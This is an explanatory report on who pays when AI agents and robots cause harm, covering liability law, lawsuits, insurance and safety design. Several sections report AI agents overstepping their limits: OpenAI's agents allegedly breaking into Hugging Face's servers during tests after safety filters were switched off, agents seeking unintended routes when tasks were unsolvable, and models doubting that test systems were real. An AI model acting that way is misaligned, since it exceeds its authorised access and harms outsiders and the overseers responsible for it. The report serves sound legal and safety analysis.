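Disputes over how to divide the compensation could take years, so IMDA's group also considered naming one party to pay victims first and recover the money from others later. Britain already does this for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the people injured, including anyone in the car. The injured people do not have to prove carelessness or a defect.

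Suppose a self-driving van breaks a cyclist's leg, causing a £50,000 loss. The insurer pays the cyclist before anyone has settled who was at fault, then tries to recover the money from the van's manufacturer or anyone else responsible. The manufacturer may end up paying if a software fault caused the crash. If everyone was careful and the van had no defect, the insurer bears the loss and spreads it across its customers' premiums.

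The Act also gives owners a reason to take care. If the crash happened because the owner did not install a software update they knew was critical to safety, the insurer must still pay the cyclist but can recover the money from the owner. A cyclist who was partly to blame receives less.

The scheme covers death, injury and most damage to other people's property, but only when caused by vehicles the government has approved as self-driving. A driver-assistance system that needs constant human attention, as Autopilot does, would not qualify, so someone in Angulo's position would have to claim against the driver or the manufacturer in the ordinary way.

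Lawmakers could not easily create a similar scheme for Alice's assistant. Britain already required drivers to carry insurance, so the Act could build on existing policies. Alice has no such policy, and an agent that leaks documents can harm people around the world within minutes.

### Why a robot does not count as an employee

If a contractor's human inspector carelessly overlooks a thin patch in a tank and a resident is hurt as a result, the contractor usually has to compensate the resident, even if it trained and supervised the inspector well. This is vicarious liability, in which an employer pays for its employee's wrong.

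The UKJT concludes that vicarious liability cannot apply to an AI system, because a party can be liable in this way only for another legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

Replacing the inspector with a robot could therefore deprive the resident of a claim. If the contractor's employee carelessly misses a patch, the resident does not have to prove that the contractor itself was at fault. If the robot misses the same patch, the resident has to prove that the contractor itself was careless or that the robot was defective. The robot may still be the better choice if it misses fewer patches, but the residents it does harm could find it harder to get compensation.

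English law partly closes this gap through non-delegable duties, which a party cannot escape by giving the work to someone else. For example, an employer must provide a safe system of work, and a hospital must treat its patients safely. Mishcon de Reya reports that, in the UKJT's view, a party with such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm the party had to prevent, even if using the AI was not negligent.

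In the panel's example, a National Health Service hospital trust cannot avoid liability for a faulty diagnostic tool by blaming the developer, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. It can ask the developer to contribute afterwards. In the tank example, this rule could help the contractor's technician, who is an employee, but would not normally help a resident.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

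Since January 1, 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred companies from answering any of these claims by arguing that the AI system "autonomously caused the harm". The bar applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes both phrases.

This is much narrower than strict liability. The plaintiff still has to prove every part of the claim, and the law expressly lets the defendant argue about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If Alice lived in California, Company Y could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose to hack Z by itself, but it could still argue that it had tested the agent properly and had no reason to expect a hack. If a court agreed, Z and the strangers would be no better off than in Singapore.

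AB 316 matters most when a company was careless and wants to argue that its carelessness didn't cause the harm because the agent acted independently. The law settles part of the argument about "rogue" agents, because calling an agent rogue is no longer a complete defense.

### LASST v. OpenAI

The first prominent test of AB 316 is a lawsuit over the break-in at Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026. The case appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its own rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

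LASST claims that OpenAI violated California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which forbids accessing computers "knowingly and without permission". It is suing under the state's unfair competition law, which requires it to show that it was itself injured. LASST says its staff had to divert dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the break-in. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but OpenAI can still dispute whether LASST's work counts as an injury that the break-in caused.

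The word "knowingly" may be a bigger obstacle. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy, but it does not establish that anyone at the company knew what the agents were doing. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Its evidence includes OpenAI's decision to switch off the safety filters and set its agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. That decision and the restart of the tests in July support a claim of recklessness. They suggest that OpenAI knew its agents might break out, but not that it knew they were inside Hugging Face's servers.

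Singapore's highest court faced a simpler version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, which IMDA discusses. After a technical failure, a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange wanted to cancel the trades. The majority let the trades stand because it found that the programmer had not known of the mistake when writing the software. A dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader would recognise the price as an obvious error.

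The majority's test suits a program that follows fixed rules. If a court applied it to an AI agent, the test could protect a company because its agent did something no programmer had imagined. The decision is not binding in California, but a court there will also have to decide whose knowledge counts.

LASST is seeking a court order, not damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents, and from unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes such an order would lead the whole industry to change how it develops models. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". No ruling has been reported.

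Hugging Face is not a party to the case. Whitmer told WIRED that LASST went ahead because the "obvious potential plaintiff" was not acting, for what he called "structural reasons". If LASST wins, OpenAI may have to work differently, but Hugging Face will still have paid for its own repairs.

### Government lawsuits and investigations

Public authorities can act when victims do not. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

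Bonta argues that this makes OpenAI a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers or interferes with the public at large, so the claim does not depend on one victim's losses. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he describes. Taking away those profits would reduce the reward for running the risk, but would not by itself compensate Hugging Face.

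OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and it cites its technical reports and stronger safeguards as evidence that it takes the problem seriously. Other laboratories' failures help show that the problem is hard to solve, but they also make it harder for any laboratory to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. In September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. Uthmeier also leads the brief supporting Tesla, which warns against discouraging innovation. He treats the two companies differently, but his positions are compatible because the OpenAI request concerns future danger and the Tesla brief concerns the size of a punishment.

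The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny. Such an investigation can lead to orders or penalties, but a business such as Hugging Face would normally have to bring its own claim for compensation.

### Whether existing law is enough

The UKJT believes English law can largely handle harm from AI without a special liability law, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Most of IMDA's group also thought courts could deal with many cases by adapting contract and negligence law. Judges have adapted old rules to new machines before, and a law written around today's agents could soon be out of date.

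But a court can easily decide a case and still leave the victim uncompensated. If nobody breached a duty and no product was defective, the law is clear that the ten strangers bear their own losses. The UKJT set out to explain the existing law, so its confidence is weak evidence that the results are fair. Courts have also decided few cases about harm from AI.

The more worried members of IMDA's group suggested record-keeping duties, legal presumptions in the victim's favour and cheaper ways to settle disputes. These would help the strangers if Y had skipped a test and they could not afford to prove it. If Y had been careful, the strangers would still lose, because Y could rebut a presumption of fault with its test records. Paying them in that case would require strict liability or a compensation fund, and lawmakers would have to decide who should finance the fund.

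Even when a rule makes one party liable, another may end up bearing the cost. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls application developers and deployers the "squeezed middle". They are more likely to be liable for negligence than the firm that trained the model, and they may be unable to pass that liability back to the firm by contract.

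## How contracts and insurance move the cost

A deployer that has to compensate someone can try to pass the cost to its suppliers or its insurer. How much it can pass on depends mainly on contracts the firms signed before the accident.

### How a contract divides a loss

In a disclaimer, a seller declines to promise something, such as that an agent will follow every instruction. A liability cap limits what the seller pays if it is at fault, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss, usually when an outsider makes a claim. Either party to the contract can give one. A developer may promise to cover its customers against copyright claims, while its customers promise to cover the developer against claims arising from how they used the agent.

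Suppose the tank inspection robot reports a thin wall as sound because its model misread a photograph. The wall splits, and a court orders the inspection contractor to pay an injured resident $600,000. The robot maker's contract with the contractor has an $80,000 cap, and the model developer's contract with the robot maker has a $20,000 cap. If each firm recovers as much as its contract allows, they divide the cost like this:

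| Firm | Pays | Recovers | Left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection contractor | $600,000 | $80,000 | $520,000 |
| Robot maker | $80,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Model developer | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

The developer's model made the error, but the developer bears about 3% of the loss.

There are good reasons to cap a developer's liability. The developer may not know whether a customer will use its model to check tanks or sort photographs, while the contractor knows the tank and can order a second inspection. With unlimited liability, the developer might have to charge customers who only sort photographs more to cover the risk of tank inspections. This argument is weaker for faults that customers can neither see nor correct, such as those caused by poor training of the model.

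In principle, a contractor that expected a liability cap to cost it $5,000 a year could avoid the loss by demanding a price $5,000 lower or finding another supplier. But a small firm seldom knows that figure, and it usually has to accept the seller's standard terms. A large customer can negotiate a higher cap because the seller would rather change the contract than lose the sale. A deployer can be left with the risk if a powerful customer demands an indemnity from it and a powerful developer refuses to give it one.

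In England, a business cannot use a contract to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, but companies have more freedom to divide financial losses between them. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a likely dispute over the facts, in which a business blames the developer of an AI agent, and the developer replies that the business set the agent up wrongly or gave it too much access.

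### People outside the contract

The resident never agreed to the $80,000 cap, so it does not limit any claim the resident has against the robot maker. But the maker's promise to reimburse the contractor usually does not help the resident, because the maker owes that money to the contractor. If the contractor goes bankrupt, the resident may have to share the money with the contractor's other creditors. English law lets outsiders enforce a contract term meant to benefit them, but firms can exclude that right and often do.

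Outsiders also have no influence over the price. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models an agent that works inside a user's account on an online platform. Its provider invests too little in safety because the platform and other people bear some of the harm. The platform can protect itself by refusing the agent, but it might also use that power to block useful competitors. Zhang and Xu therefore propose requiring platforms to admit agents that meet standards anyone can check, such as clear authorisation from the user and a record of what the agent did. This would let a platform insist on precautions before any harm occurs, which a resident living beside a chemical plant cannot do with the robot.

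### What insurance pays for

First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own losses, and third-party insurance covers claims that others make against the policyholder. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, a first-party policy held by Hugging Face could have paid to rebuild its servers, and a third-party policy held by OpenAI could have paid a claim by Hugging Face.

Third-party insurance normally pays only if the policyholder is legally liable. If the law requires fault and everyone was careful, even a very large liability policy pays the victim nothing. The victim's own first-party insurance can cover this loss because it does not depend on anyone else's fault. The victim's insurer spreads the cost across its customers' premiums, even if none of them used the agent. If someone was at fault, the insurer can usually try to recover the money from them.

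### Losses without a hacker

Most cyber insurance policies assume that a specific security event causes the loss, such as an employee stealing data, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). An AI agent can cause a similar loss using access its owner deliberately gave it. In one example, a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws, but the agent exploits one and exposes sensitive data. Because there was no hacker and the agent had permission to be on the network, the insurer might argue that no security event took place.

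Hugging Face would have had a simpler claim because OpenAI's agents entered its servers without permission, but an insurer might dispute whether an AI agent counts as an attacker. *When AI goes off-script*, a commentary on the incident by the law firm Browne Jacobson, says it is "far from clear" whether an agent's own actions trigger existing cover.

Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither expressly includes nor excludes a risk. More than 90% of their exposure to AI agents may come from conventional policies not designed for agents, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The company insures agents, so it benefits if buyers think their old policies are inadequate. Silent cover can help a victim if a court reads a vague policy generously. But insurers have not charged for the risk, which gives them a reason to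 contest claims or rewrite the policy.

They did the same with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, the Lloyd's insurance market told its members to state in their property reinsurance contracts whether they covered cyber losses.

### What insurers changed in 2026

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI, according to Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*. Insurers can choose to add it to general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover injuries to other people and damage to their property. Without the exclusion, such a policy might pay an injured neighbour. In the tank case, coverage could depend on whether the model that reads the photographs counts as generative AI.

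Some insurers have gone further and added "absolute" exclusions for claims arising from any use of AI to policies covering company directors or employment disputes. Fenwick warns that exclusions in several policies can overlap, so a company with plenty of insurance may have no cover for a particular accident.

Cyber insurers have mostly continued to cover incidents involving AI. QBE regards AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk" and still covers conventional cyber incidents that AI causes. In September Beazley issued an amendment that expressly addresses AI-related events within its existing cover, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026). MSIG was reviewing its policy wording in August, and its North American head of cyber, Ryan Kratz, expected that insurers would have to keep reviewing theirs.

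QBE and Beazley have also set lower limits for some AI risks, including regulatory fines and the bills that thieves run up on a company's AI account. The Financial Times suggested that this could lead to narrower cover. Assured (2026), whose clients buy cyber insurance, replied that most policies had never expressly covered those bills, so even a low limit makes the cover more certain. It also knew of no insurer that had refused a cyber claim because AI was involved. That is reassuring about conventional attacks, but it leaves open how insurers will treat losses that an AI agent causes without an attack.

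Some insurance executives told Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal, that parts of the industry were discussing further exclusions. One would exclude losses from a single model failing at many companies at once. Another would exclude losses from an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision. The second exclusion would remove much of the residual risk from cyber policies, since that risk includes harm that occurs when nothing has malfunctioned.

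Other insurers now sell policies written for these losses. Armilla AI (2026) raised the limit on its AI liability policy to $25 million per organisation in January. The policy covers losses caused when agents make wrong decisions or misuse their tools. The insurer Chaucer combines $10 million of cyber cover with a separate Armilla policy of $25 million or more for AI losses without a cyber event, according to Reinsurance News. Cowbell's Prime One, a cyber policy that expressly includes AI incidents, has a limit of up to $10 million (Insurance Journal, 2026).

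Cowbell also plans to sell a separate policy for businesses that use agents, starting on January 1, 2027. The policy covers an "AI Incident", which can mean that an agent exceeded its authority or acted without a required approval, so the policyholder doesn't have to show that a hack occurred. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), it may cover the business's own losses and other people's claims for injury or property damage. It may also pay fines and punitive damages where the law allows, which would weaken penalties meant to change the business's behaviour.

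Announcements like these are an imperfect guide to what insurers will pay. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It relies mainly on public descriptions, not signed policies, and treats its count of covered risks as an upper limit.

### Why agents are hard to insure

Insurers have few past claims to help them set a price. Li adds in the actuaries' magazine article *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents behave unpredictably and leave little record of what they did. Insurers also cannot easily price liability without knowing who will be liable. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

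Insurers are starting to ask how companies control their agents. Browne Jacobson reports that they distinguish between AI under meaningful human supervision and fully autonomous AI. A premium discount for supervision could reward the wrong precaution if a company earned it by adding approval prompts, since users approve nearly all of them. A discount for limiting what an agent can access would be better, because those limits hold even when nobody is watching.

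The hardest losses to insure are those that hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 companies a $10 million policy each, and each company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a full claim in a given year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year on average. If the claims are independent, it will rarely receive more than a few in a year. If they all depend on a fault in the same model, it will receive none in most years, but in a bad year it will owe $10 billion.

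### When nobody can pay the whole loss

Suppose a small contractor uses an AI agent to control pumps at a chemical plant. The agent makes a mistake that causes $50 million of harm to people nearby, and a court holds the contractor liable for all of it.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Harm | $50 million |
| Contractor's assets | $2 million |
| Contractor's insurance | $10 million |
| Developer's capped indemnity | $1 million |
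| **Unpaid harm** | **$37 million** |

Even if all the available money reaches the victims, they recover only 26% of their losses. With Armilla's $25 million limit instead, they would still be $22 million short.

Economists call a party "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders it to pay. The problem begins before the accident, because a company has too little financial reason to prevent harm it could never pay for. In Shavell's notation, a company that could pay for all the harm h would try to minimise

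x + p(x)h,

the cost of care plus expected harm. An uninsured company whose assets w are worth less than h can lose only those assets, so it minimises

x + p(x)w.

Suppose the contractor could pay $150,000 a year for an independent shut-off system that reduces the annual chance of the accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. Expected harm would fall from $500,000 to $100,000 a year, so the system is well worth buying. But without insurance, the contractor's own expected loss would fall only from $20,000 to $4,000, a saving of $16,000, so it would not buy the system.

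The $10 million policy helps only if the insurer checks for the shut-off system. If the premium equals the expected payout, the system lowers the premium from $100,000 to $20,000 a year. Adding the $16,000 brings the contractor's savings to $96,000, which is still less than the system costs. If the insurer charges the same premium with or without the system, the contractor again saves only $16,000.

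The contractor may not want the policy, because it has only $2 million to lose and any cover beyond that mainly protects the victims.

### Compulsory insurance and bonds

Weil and colleagues suggest requiring insurance for some uses of AI, as most places do for driving. If the contractor had to carry $48 million of cover, the shut-off system would reduce its premium from $480,000 to $96,000 a year. The system would also reduce the contractor's own expected loss, bringing its total saving to $400,000 a year. This equals the reduction in expected harm, so the contractor would buy the system. About $17 million of cover would also make the system worth buying, but an accident would still leave the victims $30 million short of full compensation.

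Compulsory insurance works only if insurers will sell it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that if deployers are strictly liable but cannot manage or insure the risk, liability becomes an obstacle to using agents at all. Sometimes that would be the right outcome, since a job that cannot cover the cost of its accidents may not be worth doing. But insurers may refuse because they lack data, and a requirement to buy $48 million of cover could then stop safe work as well as dangerous work. A government could start with a lower requirement and raise it as the market grows. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that coverage limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

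A company that posts a bond sets money aside before it starts work and loses that money if it causes harm. This gives the company a strong reason to be careful and prevents its owners from withdrawing the money before victims can claim it. But a contractor with $2 million cannot deposit $37 million. A bank could guarantee the money for a fee, but it would have to judge the risk much as an insurer does. Large bonds therefore suit wealthy developers better than small deployers.

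Weil and colleagues also propose larger punitive damages to deal with catastrophes too big to insure. A court could impose them after a smaller accident that might have been much worse, while the company can still pay. This too works better against a large developer, since a contractor with $2 million could not pay a large penalty.

### Paying first and compensation funds

Another remedy is to make a party with more money pay the victims first, as British insurers do for self-driving cars. If the developer had to pay the full $50 million, it could recover up to $12 million from the contractor and its insurer and would bear the other $38 million. The victims would no longer depend on the contractor's finances. The developer would also save an expected $304,000 a year if the contractor installed the shut-off system, so it could afford to buy the system itself, or it could refuse to supply contractors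 without one. However, developers might also refuse to supply small customers who work safely but have little insurance.

A compensation fund can pay victims even when nobody is liable, which none of the other remedies does by itself. Its effect on safety depends on who finances it and how. Suppose 1,000 contractors like this one pay equal shares into a fund that covers the missing $37 million after each accident. One contractor's shut-off system would reduce the fund's expected payments by $296,000 a year, but that contractor's own contribution by only $296. Charging riskier contractors more would give them a stronger reason to take care, and charging for each use would also discourage jobs not worth their full cost.

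American nuclear power combines compulsory insurance with a shared fund. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large nuclear plant must carry $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the owners contribute afterwards, up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The insurance also covers suppliers, so victims have less need to prove whose part failed. Because every owner may have to pay for an accident at someone else's plant, each has a reason to care how the others run theirs. But the law caps liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about further losses. The cap recreates the judgment-proof problem at a much higher level, because owners have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond it.

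*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the developers of the most advanced models insure one another through a similar pool. Like reactor owners, these developers are few, so a regulator could identify them and collect their contributions. A pool would be much harder to run for the many businesses that use agents. The paper also mentions catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a disaster happens, and government support for the largest losses. If a government promised that support without charging for it, developers would keep the profits from risky systems while taxpayers paid for the worst accidents.

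## Design choices that shift risk toward or away from outsiders

Insurance and compensation funds pay for harm after it happens. Better design can prevent some of that harm, but a safeguard that protects the company using a machine may do nothing for the company's neighbours, or even put them in more danger.

Engineers usually begin by asking whether a dangerous task is necessary. They leave warnings until last, because a warning works only if somebody acts on it.

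### The order of safety measures

For the robot that inspects the chemical tank, the choices might look like this:

| Measure | In the tank case | Whom it protects | What it costs the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the task | Switch to a harmless solvent | Everyone | A dearer or less effective solvent |
| Isolate it | Empty and air the tank and block its pipes before the robot goes in | Staff and neighbours | Days of lost production |
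| Limit the robot's reach | Give it a camera but no control over valves | Staff and neighbours | Someone has to work the valves |
| Make actions reversible | Refill the tank with water first and look for leaks | Mostly neighbours | Time, and dirty water to clean |
| Stop when unsure | Keep the tank empty until a person has checked any blurred photograph | Mostly neighbours | Delays and extra inspections |
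| Warn people | Install a siren that tells residents to stay indoors | Residents who hear it and can act | Very little |

Avoiding a task helps outsiders only if the task was not protecting them. If the company stopped inspecting the tank, no worker or robot would have to enter it, but the walls would keep corroding and the neighbours would be in more danger.

The water test works because leaking water does no harm, whereas nobody can recover vapour once it escapes. Software can offer a similar safeguard by keeping deleted files in a holding folder for 30 days, but a holding folder does not help once an agent has published someone's private data.

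Designers have to decide whether a robot should stop or carry on in situations they never considered. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) divides a robot's possible situations into safe, dangerous and unlabelled ones. Designers can let the robot carry on until it reaches a situation they know to be dangerous, or make it stop unless they know the situation is safe. Gleirscher adopts the first approach and warns that the second can be too restrictive. Letting the robot carry on saves the company delays but leaves other people exposed to dangers that nobody labelled.

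A company that could never pay for the worst accident its robot could cause has too little financial reason to make the robot stop. But stopping can also be dangerous, since a robotaxi that stops at an intersection can delay an ambulance.

A siren costs the company little because residents do most of the work of protecting themselves. They have to hear it, shut their windows and stay inside. An approval prompt shown to the robot's operator gives residents even less protection, because they never see it.

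### Exclusion zones around robots

A fence separates a factory robot from the people around it. Where workers need to come and go, a scanner can detect anyone who approaches and stop the robot. If a person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the robot's arm takes half a second to stop, the scanner has to detect them at least 0.8 metres before they come within the arm's reach. If a heavier load doubles the stopping time, the distance doubles too. The company gives up floor space for this detection zone and loses work whenever someone steps into it.

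In a public place, an exclusion zone can move the danger instead of removing it. The householder with the roof-clearing robot could close the pavement, but the 500 people who use it might then walk in the road. Falling ice gives each of them a 1 in 10 million chance of death over the winter. If walking in traffic adds a greater risk than that, the closure leaves them worse off. A net below the edge of the roof would catch the ice without sending anyone into the road, though the householder would have to pay for the net.

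### Permitted targets for an AI agent

A list of permitted targets is meant to keep an agent that tests computer security away from other people's systems. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its outside testing partners to state the allowed targets, allowed actions and network limits in every prompt. It wants testers to phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The prompts in its own incidents had instead stated that there was no internet access, which may have led the models to question whether the systems they saw were real.

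Instructions work only if the model follows them, so Anthropic also asks testers to use an isolated environment, normally with no outside connection except to the model itself, and to check that isolation before every evaluation. If the agent goes beyond its permitted targets or actions, monitoring software should end the exercise and alert a person. Testers should also confirm beforehand that the task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when it is not.

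The list of targets can be wrong. In one of the incidents, the invented target had the same name as a real website, so a tester who put that name on the list would have been telling the agent to attack a real company. Anthropic's practices do not include confirming who owns a target, but a simple check would probably have caught the mistake. The tester could try to place a random code on the target website and start the agent only if the code appeared there. The tester could not have placed the code on a stranger's site, so the agent would not have started.

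Confirming that the customer owns the listed systems takes the tester a little time, but it protects outsiders whose systems might be mistaken for the customer's. Restricting the agent to those systems makes the test somewhat less realistic, because real attackers move from one system to the next. The ownership check also has to cover everything the agent might touch. A customer may own a website but rent space on the server, and cannot give permission to attack the server's other customers.

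### Software that weighs people's risks

Some machines cannot keep away from people. A car that moves over to give a cyclist more room comes closer to oncoming traffic, so its software divides the risk between them whether or not its designers meant it to. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, make that division explicit. Their program repeats four steps as the car drives:

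1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one puts on every road user.
2. It sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other path is left.
3. It gives each remaining path a cost, based on risk, progress and comfort.
4. It follows the cheapest path for a moment, then starts again.

The program calculates risk as probability times harm. It scores harm from 0 to 1 using the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle and point of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. The score excludes age and gender by design.

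Suppose the car has to choose between two manoeuvres, with these risks in millionths:

| | Manoeuvre A | Manoeuvre B |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 2 | 5 |
| Pedestrian | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 9 |
| Worst individual risk | 6 | 5 |
| Difference between the two people | 4 | 1 |

Minimising total risk means choosing A, as does putting the passenger first. Reducing the highest individual risk means choosing B, which raises the passenger's risk by 3 in a million and lowers the pedestrian's by 2 in a million.

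Geisslinger and colleagues combine several rules. Their formula includes the average risk and the difference between people's risks, each with its own weight. If the average has a weight of 1 and the difference has a weight of w, these two parts of the formula come to

A: 4 + 4w

B: 4.5 + w

B is the better option when w is more than 1/6, so even a modest concern for equality changes the choice. Equality could not be the only rule, because a manoeuvre that put a risk of 9 in a million on each person would then rank above both of these.

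The formula also has a term for the worst possible harm, which, unlike the worst risk, ignores probability. Suppose A's risk of 6 in a million came from a 20 in a million chance of a collision with a harm of 0.3, and B's risk of 4 in a million came from a 5 in a million chance of a collision with a harm of 0.8. If the passenger's injuries would be milder in both cases, this term would favour A. If the maximum acceptable risk were 5 in a million, the program would have to choose B, whatever the weights.

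Another term gives less weight to the risk of people who break traffic rules. If the pedestrian had stepped out illegally and the program counted only half their risk, the totals would be 5 for A and 7 for B. The program always counts some of a rule-breaker's risk, and it assigns motor vehicles some responsibility just for being heavy. But Geisslinger and colleagues concede that the program could not easily distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

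They compared their program, with equal weights, with a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users across 2,000 simulated scenarios. These risks were significantly lower for pedestrians and cyclists under their program and similar for the car. The simulated accidents give weaker support, since harm to other road users was about the same under both programs. There were few accidents to compare, and the simulated people did not react to the car.

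Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this program estimates risk only from the car's perspective. Cutting in front of another driver may be safe according to the car's sensors, but a driver who has not seen the car in their blind spot cannot prepare for it. In 683 simulated scenarios, they had a car minimise its own risk, other people's risk or the average of the two. Minimising the average rather than its own risk raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only other people's risk worked worst, because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer.

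These results also come from simulated traffic that did not react, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the car. The results are a good reason to test such software on real roads, but they don't prove that it would save lives there. Geisslinger and colleagues want society to agree on the weights. A manufacturer that chose the weights by itself would have a reason to favour passengers, because they pay for the car or the ride.

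### Acting for one user or for thousands of copies

A passenger rides in one self-driving car, but its designer decides how every copy weighs risks. This raises what Thoma calls the moral proxy problem, which is whether an AI system should take risks as its individual user would or as someone responsible for thousands of copies would.

Besides the car that can change lanes, Thoma discusses an automated rescue centre that can send a team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Going to the second would save more people on average (1.5), but Thoma thinks many human coordinators would choose the first and that this choice is reasonable.

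A regulator who sets one policy for many such emergencies faces different odds:

| Emergencies | Saved by always choosing the certain rescue | Average saved by always taking the gamble | Chance that the gamble saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% |

Over a hundred emergencies, the gamble is almost certain to save more people, and refusing it looks much too cautious. Pooling helps less when the gamble has only a small advantage. If the chance of saving three people were 34%, the gamble would save an average of 1.02 lives per emergency, and even over a hundred emergencies it would have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than refusing it would.

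Thoma's calculation assumes that the emergencies are independent, but copies of one system can share a mistake. If all hundred rescues depended on the same untested map, the teams would save either 300 people or nobody, and the chance of doing worse would still be 50%. Someone responsible for thousands of copies can therefore accept risks that vary from case to case, but should be much more cautious about a fault that could affect every copy.

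Thoma offers two main arguments for following the user's view of risk. People reasonably disagree about risk, so a company should not impose its own view on them. It also seems unfair to hold users responsible for a choice they did not design and would not have made. An argument against following users is that designers make thousands of choices at once, and would have to ignore the extra deaths that a cautious setting causes. Luck also affects whose car ends up in an emergency, which is a reason to hold the company or all its users responsible instead of the individual owner.

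The argument from disagreement is strongest when the user bears the loss. Passengers may choose how much risk to take with their own lives, but not with a pedestrian's. When outsiders are exposed to the risk, designers and regulators should consider all copies of the system together, even though this gives them control over decisions that individuals used to make.

### How bold an agent should be

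*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two ways to set an agent's attitude to risk. A "proxy agent" copies its user's attitude. The developer largely chooses the attitude of an "off-the-shelf tool", and users pick from a menu of options, as they might pick an investment fund.

An AI system that copies its user's attitude to risk can endanger other people. In one example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, a passenger hates being late, so the car drives 30 miles per hour over the speed limit. Developers could prevent this with guardrails that rule out reckless settings whatever the user wants. For off-the-shelf tools, the same researchers recommend publishing track records, such as how often each version of a travel assistant makes people miss flights. A delivery robot's record would also need to count the people it hit, who had no part in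 choosing the robot.

The philosopher Lara Buchak would have developers who don't know a user's attitude to risk assume the most cautious reasonable one. A carpool driver, for example, needs the passengers' permission to set off with broken seat belts, but not to fix them first and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that too much caution can also hurt users by depriving them of gains. This reply is much weaker for outsiders, who would share the danger but usually not the gains.

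Agents may also make taking risks more attractive to their users. Many people would refuse a single coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Over 100 tosses, the average gain is $12,500 and the chance of losing money overall is only about 7%, so more people would accept. An agent can give its user many such bets. But if each bet also exposes the same bystander to a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury, the bystander's risk over 100 bets grows to about 1 in 100.

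Developers also need to know how much risk their models tend to take. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares six models with 100 people on navigation, medical triage and investment tasks. Most of the models were consistent within each task, and their order from most to least cautious stayed fairly stable across tasks. The models' attitudes to risk also covered a narrower range than the people's, so a user may struggle to find a model that matches their own.

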